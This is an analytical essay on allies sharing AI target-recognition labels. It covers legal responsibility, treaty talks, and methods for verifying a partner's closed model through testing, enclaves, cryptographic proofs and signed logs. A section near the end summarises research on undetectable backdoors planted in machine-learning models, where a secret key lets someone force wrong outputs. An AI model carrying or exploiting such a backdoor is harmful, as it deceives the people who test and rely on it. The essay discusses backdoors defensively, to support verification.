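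In the last version, A behaved worst, yet it escapes Article 16 because it kept B's officer ignorant enough to make a reasonable mistake. Other rules may still apply to A. If its staff chose the target and recommended the bomb, they arguably helped to plan the attack, so Article 57 would apply to them directly. Under an article common to all four Geneva Conventions, states must also "ensure respect" for the Conventions. Boutin reads this as a duty not to assist violations and to seek to make partners comply, and notes that it can apply when a state should have known about a violation. However, how far the duty extends to other states' conduct is disputed, so it would be a less certain basis for a claim than A's own part in planning the strike.

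### Does AI change state responsibility?

Boutin and Pacholska agree that a state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software, but they differ over how much AI changes the legal analysis. Boutin argues that state responsibility depends on human conduct, and that an operator who approves recommendations too quickly to assess them may have little influence on the outcome. In that case, Boutin looks at the conduct of the people who decided to adopt the system, since they had time to ask about its limits.

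Pacholska sees no problem unique to AI. The commander is an organ of the state, so anything the commander does in that role is the state's conduct. If nobody is responsible for a mistaken attack, that is because of an old uncertainty about how the law of armed conflict treats mistakes. The same uncertainty would exist if a sentry had provided the wrong information.

Pacholska has the stronger argument about whose conduct the approval is. B's officer serves B, so even a hurried approval is an act of B. But Boutin better shows investigators where to look for the violation. If they examined only the ten minutes before the strike, they might find that the officer had done everything possible. They would learn more by asking why B had connected its officers to a model it had never tested. Boutin argues that a state can break its obligations when it develops or buys such a system, before anybody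 is harmed. Pacholska deliberately leaves those earlier duties aside, so the two accounts are largely compatible.

Pacholska also leaves open whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error. Lawyers traditionally do not treat harm from a technical error as a violation, and Pacholska rightly warns against putting every AI failure in that category. Unlike a bomb whose steering fins jam, a model that misidentifies a pipe truck as a launcher may be working exactly as designed, but in a village different from any in its training data.

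### Ramstein and the Caribbean boats

Two cases from 2025 show how states deal with doubts about a partner's strikes. Neither turned on AI.

In the first case, two Yemenis went to court in Germany over American drone strikes in Yemen. A US strike had killed members of their family in 2012, and the American air base at Ramstein relays signals for drone operations. They wanted the German government to do more to make sure that use of the base complied with international law.

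Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's attacks, but only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. The court did not find such a risk. It gave the government considerable room to assess whether an ally's legal position was tenable.

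The judgment applied the German constitution, so it does not settle what Article 16 means. If a court used the same test for shared AI, claimants would have to show more than one mislabelled truck, something like a series of similar mistakes that the partner refused to correct. They would struggle to prove a pattern if both governments kept the model's errors secret.

The same court had been stricter in 2020 in a case about Germany's foreign intelligence service. As Milanovic recounts, it ruled out sharing data if there was reason to fear that the recipient would use it to violate fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also required recipients, in principle, to agree to let Germany obtain information about how they use the data. German officials in that case were handing over the data themselves, as A does when it sends B a label.

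The second case is the American attacks on boats in the Caribbean that began in September 2025. The US government said the boats were carrying drugs. Britain had previously helped the United States find such boats so that the coast guard could stop and board them. CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected smuggling boats because it considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied the report, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters.

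If CNN's account is right, Britain withheld the information because the United States had changed how it used it. The location of a boat can help a crew board it or a drone destroy it. Britain could learn of the change because Washington announced the strikes publicly. A state that supplies AI labels may get no such warning if its partner quietly stops checking them or starts using a surveillance tool to choose targets.

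### The UN talks

New treaty rules are unlikely to settle these questions soon. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon. They failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

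The conference works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters weakened the text in the final night's talks to win over the two countries. A draft at about two in the morning still included "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference had gone.

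Even a binding treaty might not apply to the strike on the truck, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, and A's software only recommends a target while B's officer approves the attack. The treaty could cover a partner's drone that attacks by itself but not software that recommends targets to a human pilot.

States discussed military AI more broadly in informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including decision-support software, until states have adopted safeguards. The moratorium would cover A's labels, but the exchanges were not treaty negotiations. Allies that want specific rules for such labels in the next few years will have to agree on them with each other.

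## What can be verified about a partner's AI without opening it

B needs to know how good A's labels are before it can agree on terms for using them, but A will probably refuse to hand over the model. B can still learn a lot if A lets it test the model from outside and tells it which model produced each label.

### Why allies keep their models closed

The images used to train A's model reveal what A's satellites and drones can see and where A has pointed them. If the images include overhead shots of launchers inside an enemy's closed base, anyone who sees them learns that A can photograph that base. A could hand over the finished model without the images, but B, or a spy in B's network, could then copy the model.

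The model may also belong to a company that wants to protect its work. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) list commercial sensitivity and the opacity of some AI among the difficulties states face in buying such systems responsibly. They conclude that states' legal duties and policy commitments require them to be able to test suppliers' claims independently. A state that only receives labels needs this ability too, because its officers will act on those labels.

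An AI system's weaknesses are perhaps the hardest information to share. Suppose A discovers that its detector misses half of launchers with a tarpaulin over the truck bed. An enemy who learned this could hide about half its launchers by covering them with tarpaulins. If A told all 31 of its NATO allies, and each had a 1% chance of leaking the report within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 27%. But B's officer needs to know about the weakness to judge a report that an area contains no launchers.

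B's best test images may come from a satellite it has never mentioned to A, so B may be as reluctant to send its test as A is to send its model.

### What each kind of evidence shows

B has several options between relying on A's assurance and getting full access to the model, including enclaves and attestation. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular, unaltered program ran on particular hardware.

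| Evidence | What it shows | What A must reveal | What B still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and test reports | What A states about its model | Its results and test conditions | Whether the statements are true |
| B's own test through an interface | A limit on the error rate in the conditions tested | Labels and scores for B's images | How the model does elsewhere or after retraining |
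| Test by a third party or in an enclave | The same, without B showing A its images | The model, but only to the third party or the enclave | The same, and whether the third party or hardware is trustworthy |
| Attestation or a cryptographic proof with each label | That a particular model produced the label | A fingerprint of the model | Whether the label is right |

Attestation and cryptographic proofs are the hardest evidence to fake. They can show that a label B receives in June came from the same model B tested in March, but they do not measure the model's accuracy.

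### Documents and test reports

A might report that its detector finds 96% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. B has to take A's word for this, and the figures can mislead even if A is honest, because A's engineers may have adjusted the model repeatedly until it did well on one set of test images.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that such tuning can make a model worse elsewhere. In their example, developers train a system on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them.

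Overall accuracy is therefore one of the less useful figures in a test report. B learns more from which places, seasons and cameras the test covered, and how many different vehicles it included. A report that lists specific failures also deserves more trust than one that lists only successes, since A had little reason to invent the failures.

### Testing with secret images

B can check the figures itself if A provides an interface. B sends an image, and A's server returns a label and a score. B uses images whose contents it already knows, and keeps them secret until the test so that they cannot end up in A's training data. Sending the images to A's server reveals them, so B needs new ones for each test.

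Suppose the detector makes no mistakes in 300 tests. Its error rate could still be above zero, because B may have been lucky. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, B sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, B needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

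A single mistake in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. B should set the number of tests before it starts, because the bound would not be valid if B kept testing until the result looked good.

B also has to decide which error to measure. It can put an upper bound on the rate of false alarms by testing the detector on farm trucks and buses, and on the rate of missed launchers by testing it on launchers. False alarms matter most to the farmer, and a rate of 1% may be too high where launchers are rare. If one vehicle in 200 is a launcher and the detector finds 90% of them, only about 31% of the vehicles it flags are launchers. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the figure would be about 82%, so B may need the 3,000 tests where launchers are this rare.

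### What 300 clean tests do not cover

The rule of three assumes independent tests, and 300 video frames of ten trucks are not independent. If the detector is always right or always wrong about a given truck, B has effectively run only ten tests, and the upper bound on the detector's error rate is about 26%.

It also assumes that the test images resemble those the detector will see in use. A result from dry summer roads is little evidence of how the detector will perform in snow. If B wants a bound of 1% for each combination of five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two cameras, it needs 30 sets of 300 images, or 9,000 in all. Few states will have that many pictures of vehicles they have identified with certainty. The others might have to accept looser bounds, or use the detector only in conditions they have tested.

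Random samples can also miss unusual objects. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a truck loaded with pipes, a random sample of 300 vehicles has a 74% chance of containing none. The detector could then mistake every pipe truck for a launcher and still get a perfect result. B should add pipe trucks deliberately and count them separately. B can do this only for mistakes it has anticipated, which is one reason to ask A's analysts what the model has misidentified before.

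Strictly speaking, the test results no longer apply once the AI is retrained. B could run a smaller test after each update, but 30 trials without a failure would only give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

B also cannot be sure that the model labelling its test images is the one that analyses A's drone video. A might cheat, or its test server might run older software. B can avoid this problem with a field trial, in which it parks launchers, farm trucks and pipe trucks where A's drones will fly and compares the labels it receives with what it parked. A reveals nothing it would not send anyway, and the trial tests the camera, data link and message format as well as the model. But B can park only a limited number of vehicles, so it will get dozens of results rather than thousands.

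### Testing calibration

To test whether A's confidence scores are well calibrated, B collects detections with similar scores and counts how many are right. Suppose B has 400 independent detections with scores around 0.94. If the scores are well calibrated, about 376 should be right, though the count will vary by chance, usually between 367 and 385. If only 340 are right, detections with scores around 0.94 are right about 85% of the time.

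B has to repeat this for other scores, since a model's scores can be accurate at 0.94 and far too high at 0.7. With 100 detections in a group, chance could move the result by about five percentage points either way, so B could easily miss a moderate error. The mix of vehicles in the test should also match the area of operations.

B learns more about A's model from a calibration test than from a count of errors, because B receives a confidence score for every image. With enough images, B could work out what lowers the score, such as a tarpaulin or a low sun.

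### Third parties and enclaves

If A will not send its model and B will not send its images, a third party, such as a laboratory in another allied state, could receive both, run the test and report the result. Both sides would have to trust it with secrets they refuse to share with each other, and it would become an attractive target for spies.

An enclave can take over part of the third party's role. The process has four steps:

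1. A and B agree on a test program, and each examines its code.
2. The processor produces a signed attestation that it is running that program and no other.
3. A sends its model and B its images, each encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes everything else.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a similar approach to auditing. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented methods that keep the developer's model hidden from the auditor and the auditor's tests hidden from the developer, even if the tests contain classified data.

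To use an enclave, A and B must trust the company that designed the chip and the people who manage its keys. According to the workshop account, current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so the machine needs an enclosure that prevents or at least records tampering, and a chip's own attestations are unlikely to be enough when a hostile state controls the building. Allies are in an easier position because they could put the machine on neutral ground and guard it together.

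Current enclaves also work poorly with the largest AI models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) take up several terabytes. A launcher detector can be far smaller, so its size should rarely be an obstacle.

The two sides still have to agree on what the program releases. If B gets a result for every image, it can find out what causes A's model to make mistakes. If B gets only an overall error rate, it might learn that 3% of labels were wrong but not that all the mistakes involved pipe trucks. A reasonable compromise would be to release separate error rates for a few broad groups that B's officers can recognise, such as covered trucks, trucks near buildings and vehicles at night.

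### Proving which model produced a label

After B tests A's model, it wants to know that the labels it receives come from that same model. A can start by publishing a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights. A different model would have a different fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from the code.

With attestation, the chip that runs the model signs a statement that a model with this fingerprint produced the label, so B has to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. A's computer produces a file that proves mathematically that the model with this fingerprint produces this label from this image, and B can check the file without seeing the weights.

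The proof establishes that A's model labelled the image "launcher" with a score of 0.91. It would still be valid if the model were wrong and the truck were full of pipes. It also doesn't establish that the image shows the right village or that a drone took it this morning. B would need signed records from the camera for that.

In practice, A cannot change the model without B noticing. If A had to replace a supplier's model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, B would see that the fingerprint had changed and know to test again. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects independent evaluators to use proofs this way, to confirm that the model they tested is the one in service.

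A method that takes less computation is to recompute a sample. A trusted third party keeps a sealed copy of the model, runs it again on randomly chosen images and compares the labels with A's. If A had used another model for 5% of its labels, rechecking 60 randomly chosen labels would expose the switch about 95% of the time. The third party has to allow for small differences, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

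### What proofs cost in 2026

Until very recently, proofs of this kind were far too slow for large models. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a compiler that turns many kinds of AI model, including the object detector RetinaNet, into a form suitable for proofs. *DiFR* (2025) reports that such a compiler needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) on a fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still rated the technique as requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered the technique as a product.

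Two systems have since changed what can be verified. On 2 November Anthropic published FlashProve, which it describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the details. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) tests the other system, Sable, on models of around 30 billion parameters.

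Launcher detectors are usually image models. In the closest comparison, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) applied proofs to a small image model that detects faked video frames.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked-video detector, 2025 | Small image classifier | About 15 seconds per frame | Under 1 second | 23 KB |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | 135 MB |
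| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | 17 seconds | 19 MB |

FlashProve's time is an average for one chip handling many requests together. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin.

Proving still takes much more computing than running the model, about 72 to 94 times as much with FlashProve and 41 to 50 times with Sable. That is a serious expense for a company with millions of customers, but much less so for an army that wants proof of a few hundred labels a day. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents.

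Time is a bigger constraint than money. If proving a launcher detector's output took 15 seconds per frame, A could easily produce a proof for the still image that B's officer sees within ten minutes. Proving one minute of video at 30 frames a second would take seven and a half hours. A would therefore have to choose which frames to prove, and B would not know whether the detector had labeled the same truck differently a second earlier.

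Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof is still valid if someone cuts the reply short. If a language model wrote "probably a launcher, but the tubes look short", A could send B only the first three words with a valid proof. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops. But they gradually reveal the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. At 160 proofs an hour, A would reach that number in five days. Sable therefore suits only models that are already public.

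Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic does not always give the same answer twice. For one model, Sable's version matched the original's next token only 86.3% of the time in a standard test. If A uses such a version, B has to test that version rather than the original.

FlashProve's security depends partly on computer-checked proofs, but these cover only the protocol and a slow reference program. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. The program that generates FlashProve's own proofs has not been checked in this way. This should worry A more than B, because an error in that program could leak A's weights.

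B could save time by accepting weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks a sample of the calculation instead of all of it. It takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. But each check reveals some of the weights, so A might allow checks only on a model it is willing to share.

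A proof can also cover a test result. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a paper on civilian vehicles, used zero-knowledge proofs to check a vehicle's detections against known objects. The vehicle made 16 detections, 15 of them correct, but found only four of the five objects that mattered for safety. The standard required all five, so the vehicle failed. The proof took 141 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Allies could use something similar to show that a detector had passed a test without disclosing each detection, although the five images in this test are far too few to show how often a detector fails.

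### Faults that nobody can find

Even full access to a model may not reveal a fault that someone has planted. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can build a model that behaves normally in every test but lets anyone with a secret key get the wrong answer they want by changing an input very slightly.

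The paper has two main results. The first is that a fault can be hidden in any model from an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The second is that a fault can stay hidden even from an examiner who sees the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for particular training methods, which are much simpler than those used for a modern detector.

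"Undetectable" here means that finding the fault would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. B could not find the fault by hiring better inspectors.

A has little reason to sabotage an ally's strikes. The danger is more likely to come from a supplier or an employee working for an enemy, in which case A would not know about the fault either. Whoever held the key could make the model mistake a launcher for a farm truck. They would also have to alter the model's input, so protecting the video on its way from the drone would help.

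B's tests are still useful despite this result. The hidden fault has to leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact, or tests would expose it. A bound from 3,000 clean tests therefore still holds for images that nobody has manipulated.

According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), other researchers have since extended hidden faults to some neural networks and language models, under stronger assumptions. But the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these faults from those that an attacker creates by tampering with training data, which Goldwasser and colleagues had already thought would probably be detectable. Tampering with data is the more obvious attack, so inspectors still have something to look for.

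It may also be possible to remove a fault without finding it, as Goldwasser and three other researchers explored in a 2025 paper. The 2022 paper describes problems with several remedies. Further training may leave the fault in place. Adding random noise to every image can disrupt the hidden signal, but only if the defender knows roughly how strong the signal is. A could prove that it had trained the model correctly, using random numbers it did not choose, but this works poorly when A also supplies the expertise.

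B can protect itself more simply in the case of the truck by looking at it with a different sensor. Someone who can fool A's model with a slightly altered video would then also have to fool B's radar.

### How much would inspection add?

Suppose A relents and gives B the model and all its training data. B could run millions of tests without A watching and search systematically for images that fool the detector. It could keep a copy of the version it had approved. It could also see whether A had used the same base model or public images that B used for its own detector, which would make the two detectors likely to fail in the same cases.

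B would still not know why the detector assigned each label. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that even experts may be unable to audit the basis of such a model's decisions with much confidence. B also could not tell from the weights or training data whether the detector works near the village, so it would need its own labelled pictures of vehicles there.

Opening the model would probably add little to B's estimate of its accuracy if B has already run several thousand tests in the right conditions on a version it can identify. It would also be a poor substitute for testing if B has run no tests. Inspection is mainly useful for deciding what to test next. For example, an inspector who found only a dozen pipe trucks among 40,000 training images would know to include pipe trucks in the field tests.

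B could therefore ask for information about the training data, which is likely to be more useful to it than the weights, without asking for copies. A could let two cleared specialists from B look through the images at A's own site, or provide a count of vehicles by type, terrain and season. Either would reveal something about A's sources, but much less than sharing the full collection.

### Did the partner's officer really look?

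None of these methods shows whether a person examined the target, which both states may want to know. B's officer will give more weight to a label if an analyst in A has studied the video. A may be responsible for assisting unlawful strikes if it knows that B approves labels without checking them.

The obvious tool is a signed log, in which the software records each action, such as opening the video or approving the strike, and signs the entry with a key that belongs to the officer's account. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to redo all the later ones. If B sends A the latest fingerprint every hour, B cannot rewrite the log after a bad strike without A being able to tell.

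A signed log can show which account approved the target and when, which model version produced the label, and which images were on the screen, but not whether the account's owner was at the keyboard or paying attention. A video may have stayed open for ninety seconds with nobody watching it. The signatures also protect only what the software recorded, so a log could look complete even if it omitted a telephone call in which the analyst expressed doubts.

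Logs are much better evidence that a proper review didn't happen than that it did. If an officer approved 50 targets in three minutes, an average of 3.6 seconds each, nobody examined them properly. A lack of rejections can be nearly as revealing. If a team receives 200 independent recommendations with well-calibrated scores of 0.94, about 12 should be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are right is roughly four in a million. A team that rejected none of them almost certainly approved some wrong targets.

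If officers know that someone counts rejections, they may reject a few targets at random, so the partner should check whether rejected targets were wrong more often than approved ones. A written reason such as "Tubes too short, asked for second pass" is also better evidence of thought than a ticked box, unless officers paste in the same sentence each time or let software write it.

The most direct test is to put known mistakes into the target queue and see who catches them. If a team catches all of 60 planted errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share it misses. The test must be run in an exercise or on a system that cannot release a weapon, because a planted target that the team missed could kill someone. People also tend to be more careful when they know they are in an exercise, so the result may overstate how well they usually check. The test could not establish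 that an officer had looked at a particular target, because it measures only the team's general performance.

States may hesitate to share any of this, because a full log would show how fast B works, when its staff are tired and which targets it refuses. B could keep the log and send A only monthly figures, such as the typical time per target and the share rejected, while giving A the right to see the full entries after a suspected mistake. For a single urgent strike, A could also post a liaison officer in B's headquarters, who could see whether anyone had opened the video and ask what they thought of the tubes.

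## What allies can require of each other

B needs A's agreement to run tests and read logs, and before asking, B has to decide what the tests and logs should establish. In 2022 two researchers proposed a standard called ethical interoperability, under which a state should use a partner's AI system, or act on its outputs, only if it can determine that the system meets the state's own principles. The partner's approval is not enough, because the partner may have judged the system by different principles.

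The researchers' clearest example involves only one country. In a US exercise in 2020, an AI system belonging to the intelligence agencies reportedly picked out targets in satellite images, and Army artillery could use the data in less than 20 seconds. The Pentagon's principles say that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the intelligence agencies' principles did not mention this. The system could therefore meet the principles of the agencies that ran it but not those of the military that fired on its results. The researchers accept that the agencies may have been able to switch it off anyway.

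### Checking a closed system against B's principles

Secrecy makes this standard hard to apply. A could share performance figures for its detector fairly easily, but B could not learn from them whether anyone can switch the detector off, because that depends on the people and equipment around it. A description of how A uses the detector would show this, but not whether A had tested the detector throughout its life, as the Pentagon's principles require. B could learn nearly everything it needs from a full history of the system, but A would almost never release one.

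The researchers therefore propose that A check systems on B's behalf. The two states would first agree on kinds of systems and uses that are unlikely to breach either state's principles. A would then certify that a particular system falls within that agreement. A system could qualify even if it is dangerous. Aegis, an American naval combat system that several allies use, probably would because its crews can understand and control it. Software that helps choose staff for promotion might not, because it could be biased and opaque.

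Self-certification is quick and requires A to disclose little. A also has reasons to be honest, since it has already done most of the checks for itself and would damage the alliance by lying. But A can be honestly mistaken, as Dutch ministers were when they believed that experts had assessed the risk of secondary explosions at Hawija, which no one had done. A may also have no pictures of vehicles near the village. B could reasonably take A's word for how A built and supervises the model, but should measure the error rates itself.

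Some national principles are even harder to reconcile with a closed system. A 2019 French defence document tied trustworthy AI to the government's ability to audit algorithms and their training data. A state that applied this strictly could use few, if any, of its allies' models. It would have to decide whether it wanted the audit for its own sake or mainly to avoid dependence. If the aim was mainly to avoid dependence, a guarantee of continued access might be enough.

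### Before the connection opens

B should start by getting A to agree in writing on what the labels are for and where they stop being valid. In its principles, NATO already calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined use cases", and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. A written purpose guards against gradual expansion, such as using a road-monitoring tool to supply targets. Agreeing on one takes a few meetings and reveals some of B's plans. A and B must also specify who may approve a new use, or officers will improvise one mid-battle.

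Documentation clears up misunderstandings that no test would reveal, such as those about whether "launcher" includes an empty one. The National Interest argued for a shared technical glossary for this reason. B also needs to know what mix of vehicles A used for calibration and which conditions A has never tested. Known weaknesses are the riskiest to share, because an enemy could learn from a leak how to hide. A can limit the damage by listing conditions in which B should not rely on the label, such as "covered vehicles", without giving the error rate or the reason.

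B should ask for A's test results and for the chance to run its own tests. This addresses the risk that A reported its figures honestly but tested on the wrong terrain. It takes weeks of work and a supply of secret images. Some of the legal groundwork exists. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes agreements that let the United States and selected allies use each other's test sites for a fee, test jointly and post staff to each other's facilities. Eleven countries had such bilateral agreements with the United States in 2021, and ten of those countries are now in NATO. The other 21 of America's 31 NATO allies would have needed another route.

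Test results are of little use once A has replaced the model, so B needs notice of updates and the right to retest. The Cove recommends that Australia publish a rule on when an update should trigger a new legal review. But A may have retrained its model because the enemy has introduced a new vehicle, and the notice may reveal that A has seen it. If B insists on finishing its tests before its officers use the update, they will work for weeks with a model that misses the new vehicle. A could run both versions during that period, with B's officers using the new one to decide where to look and the old one to support a strike.

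### While a target is on the screen

Every detection should come with a provenance label that gives the time, the model version and whether an analyst has looked at the image. The label should also record whether the analyst has doubts, which would have given B's officer a reason to call A about the truck. A may not want to name the satellite or drone, but it could give each observation a random number and require everyone who passes the report on to keep that number. If three symbols on B's map carried the number 4471, the officer would know they came from one clip. This takes almost no time during a strike, though over months B might work out roughly how many sensors A has in the area.

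Confirmation by an independent source protects against a mistake in the model and against tampering with A's video, but it is also the requirement that takes the most time. Waiting for a drone four minutes away uses almost half of the truck's ten minutes, and the drone's sound may warn the driver. The agreement should therefore say when an officer may strike without confirmation and who can give permission. Otherwise, officers under pressure may start treating every case as an exception.

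For the most serious cases, such as a target near a hospital or a label from conditions that nobody has tested, a second person should have to approve the strike, in case the first officer is tired or overconfident. This works only if the second person looks at the evidence before hearing the first one's opinion. Requiring a second approval in too many cases slows the team. A team that can handle 24 recommendations an hour can still handle almost 22 if one in ten needs a second check of the same length, but only 12 if they all do.

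### Five procedures for the receiving unit

The Cove proposes five procedures that an Australian unit could adopt without waiting for national doctrine or a partner's consent.

1. **Call-and-response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for where the data came from. The commander repeats each element before authorising the strike. If time is short, the commander signs a checklist of the same four items.
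2. **Bias flag.** Staff mark a recommendation if nobody knows where the training data came from, if a partner provided it or if the model has recently changed. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires more documentation and can trigger a review afterwards.
3. **Second pair of eyes.** Another officer must approve strikes above a set threshold, which could be the expected harm to civilians or the fact that a partner's system made the recommendation. The unit decides how much delay to allow.
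4. **Legal script.** The legal officer runs through five questions, and the commander acknowledges each one.
5. **Review trigger.** After an AI-recommended strike, the unit records the model, the score, the checks and any flag. A higher headquarters combines the records to look for patterns.

The best question in the legal script, and in the whole set, is whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on the verification Australia holds, "independent of the AI". An officer who has only A's label would have to answer no. The script also covers the estimate of civilian harm, the origin of the data and Australia's own rules of engagement, and its last question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. But the legal officer in The Cove's scenario has thirty seconds for all five questions, which allows six for each question and its answer.

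Call-and-response ensures that the commander has heard the score, but it does not make a score of 0.94 better calibrated. The operator can read out a model identifier only if the partner has sent it, so the procedure depends on the partner agreeing to supply provenance labels. If one ally supplied most of a coalition's recommendations, nearly all of them would get the "partner-provided" flag, and officers would soon stop noticing it. Requiring a second approval under the same condition would halve the number of recommendations that the unit could handle. A "recently updated" flag would be more useful because it would be rarer.

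The Cove calls the five procedures "exemplars only" and invites units to choose one to try before their next exercise. It reports no trials of them, so there is no evidence yet that they catch mistakes or fit into ninety seconds.

### After a strike

Both states should keep their logs, along with a copy of each model version that contributed to a strike. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes a similar continuous archive for AI in command systems, recording what the system did, the sequence of decisions and what operators entered, for use in legal and tactical reviews. Without such records, an inquiry may be unable to establish why the model labelled the truck as it did. Storage is cheap, but an archive of every weakness and hesitation would be valuable to a spy. To reduce that risk, each state can keep its own part and send the other only digital fingerprints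 that would reveal later changes. The Hawija commission reported almost ten years after the strike, so deleting the records after two or three years would be too soon.

A joint investigation is meant to prevent each side from explaining only the other's part in the accident, as nearly happened in the American and British findings on the Tornado. Investigators from both countries would need clearance to see the evidence, and each state would have to promise not to black out any passage before the other's investigators had read it. Governments will resist, because a frank finding could support a legal claim against them. They could agree to publish a shorter report, as long as the full one reaches the people who can repair the system and change the procedures.

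The right to suspend the connection matters when one state finds a fault and the other wants to carry on. B might stop accepting labels after several mistakes, or A might stop sending them if it learns that B no longer checks them. Full suspension during a battle could leave troops without warnings they have come to rely on, and a government could threaten to suspend the connection to win an unrelated argument. Both risks are smaller if the agreement allows partial suspension, so that B could reject only the labels for covered trucks or those from one model version. The allies should also rehearse working without the connection, because a state that depends on it cannot realistically suspend it.

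### What NATO has adopted

NATO has adopted principles for AI and rules for data, but it has not published a standard for judging a particular model. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 lists assessment templates, an alliance-wide testing network and "growing interoperability between all AI systems" as goals. In August 2025 the alliance approved the public version of its Data Quality Framework, which explains how to measure qualities such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness and includes guidance on tracking where data came from (NATO, 2025). Allies could base provenance labels on the framework, but B could not use good records of A's video to work out how often A's model misreads it.

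NATO's certification standard for responsible AI is well behind schedule. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on it on 7 February 2023 and was to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work in its timeline but no completion. The same page describes a plan for allies to adopt new technology within 24 months at most, while work on the standard had begun more than 45 months before the page was updated.

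Even a finished standard would meet only part of B's needs. The board's mandate describes it as a "process standard", so it would cover how developers work, not how often a detector mistakes pipes for launch tubes. According to NATO, its own bodies would have to comply once the board issues the standard, but member states could choose whether to use it. Under the mandate, the board must also avoid raising unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly. NATO has no overarching standard for monitoring whether developers reduce bias in military AI, according to McDermid's *Encoded Bias*. A 2026 paper from NATO's science organisation proposes a way to assess systems against the alliance's principles, but it remains a research proposal.

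Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* (2024) reports that the Pentagon and NATO have together written a NATO version of the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who develop or buy AI. The NATO version is not public. Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's work on it, hoped that allies with similar processes could accept each other's certifications and save considerable time. That makes sense for checks whose results do not depend on location, such as whether the developers kept proper records. But a certificate from A's process reflects A's principles and test conditions, so B would still have to check the model against its own.

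### Labels and accreditation

In May 2026, Major General Lynch called for common metadata, model documentation and interfaces. This is still a proposal, and NATO's November timeline lists no such standard. According to Breaking Defense, Lynch told a geospatial intelligence conference that the next three years would determine whether allies apply the same rigour to AI as to air defence before the technology outpaces the rules. He also said that even ordinary commercial satellite data mostly enters NATO "through exceptions and workarounds", which suggests that much basic work remains.

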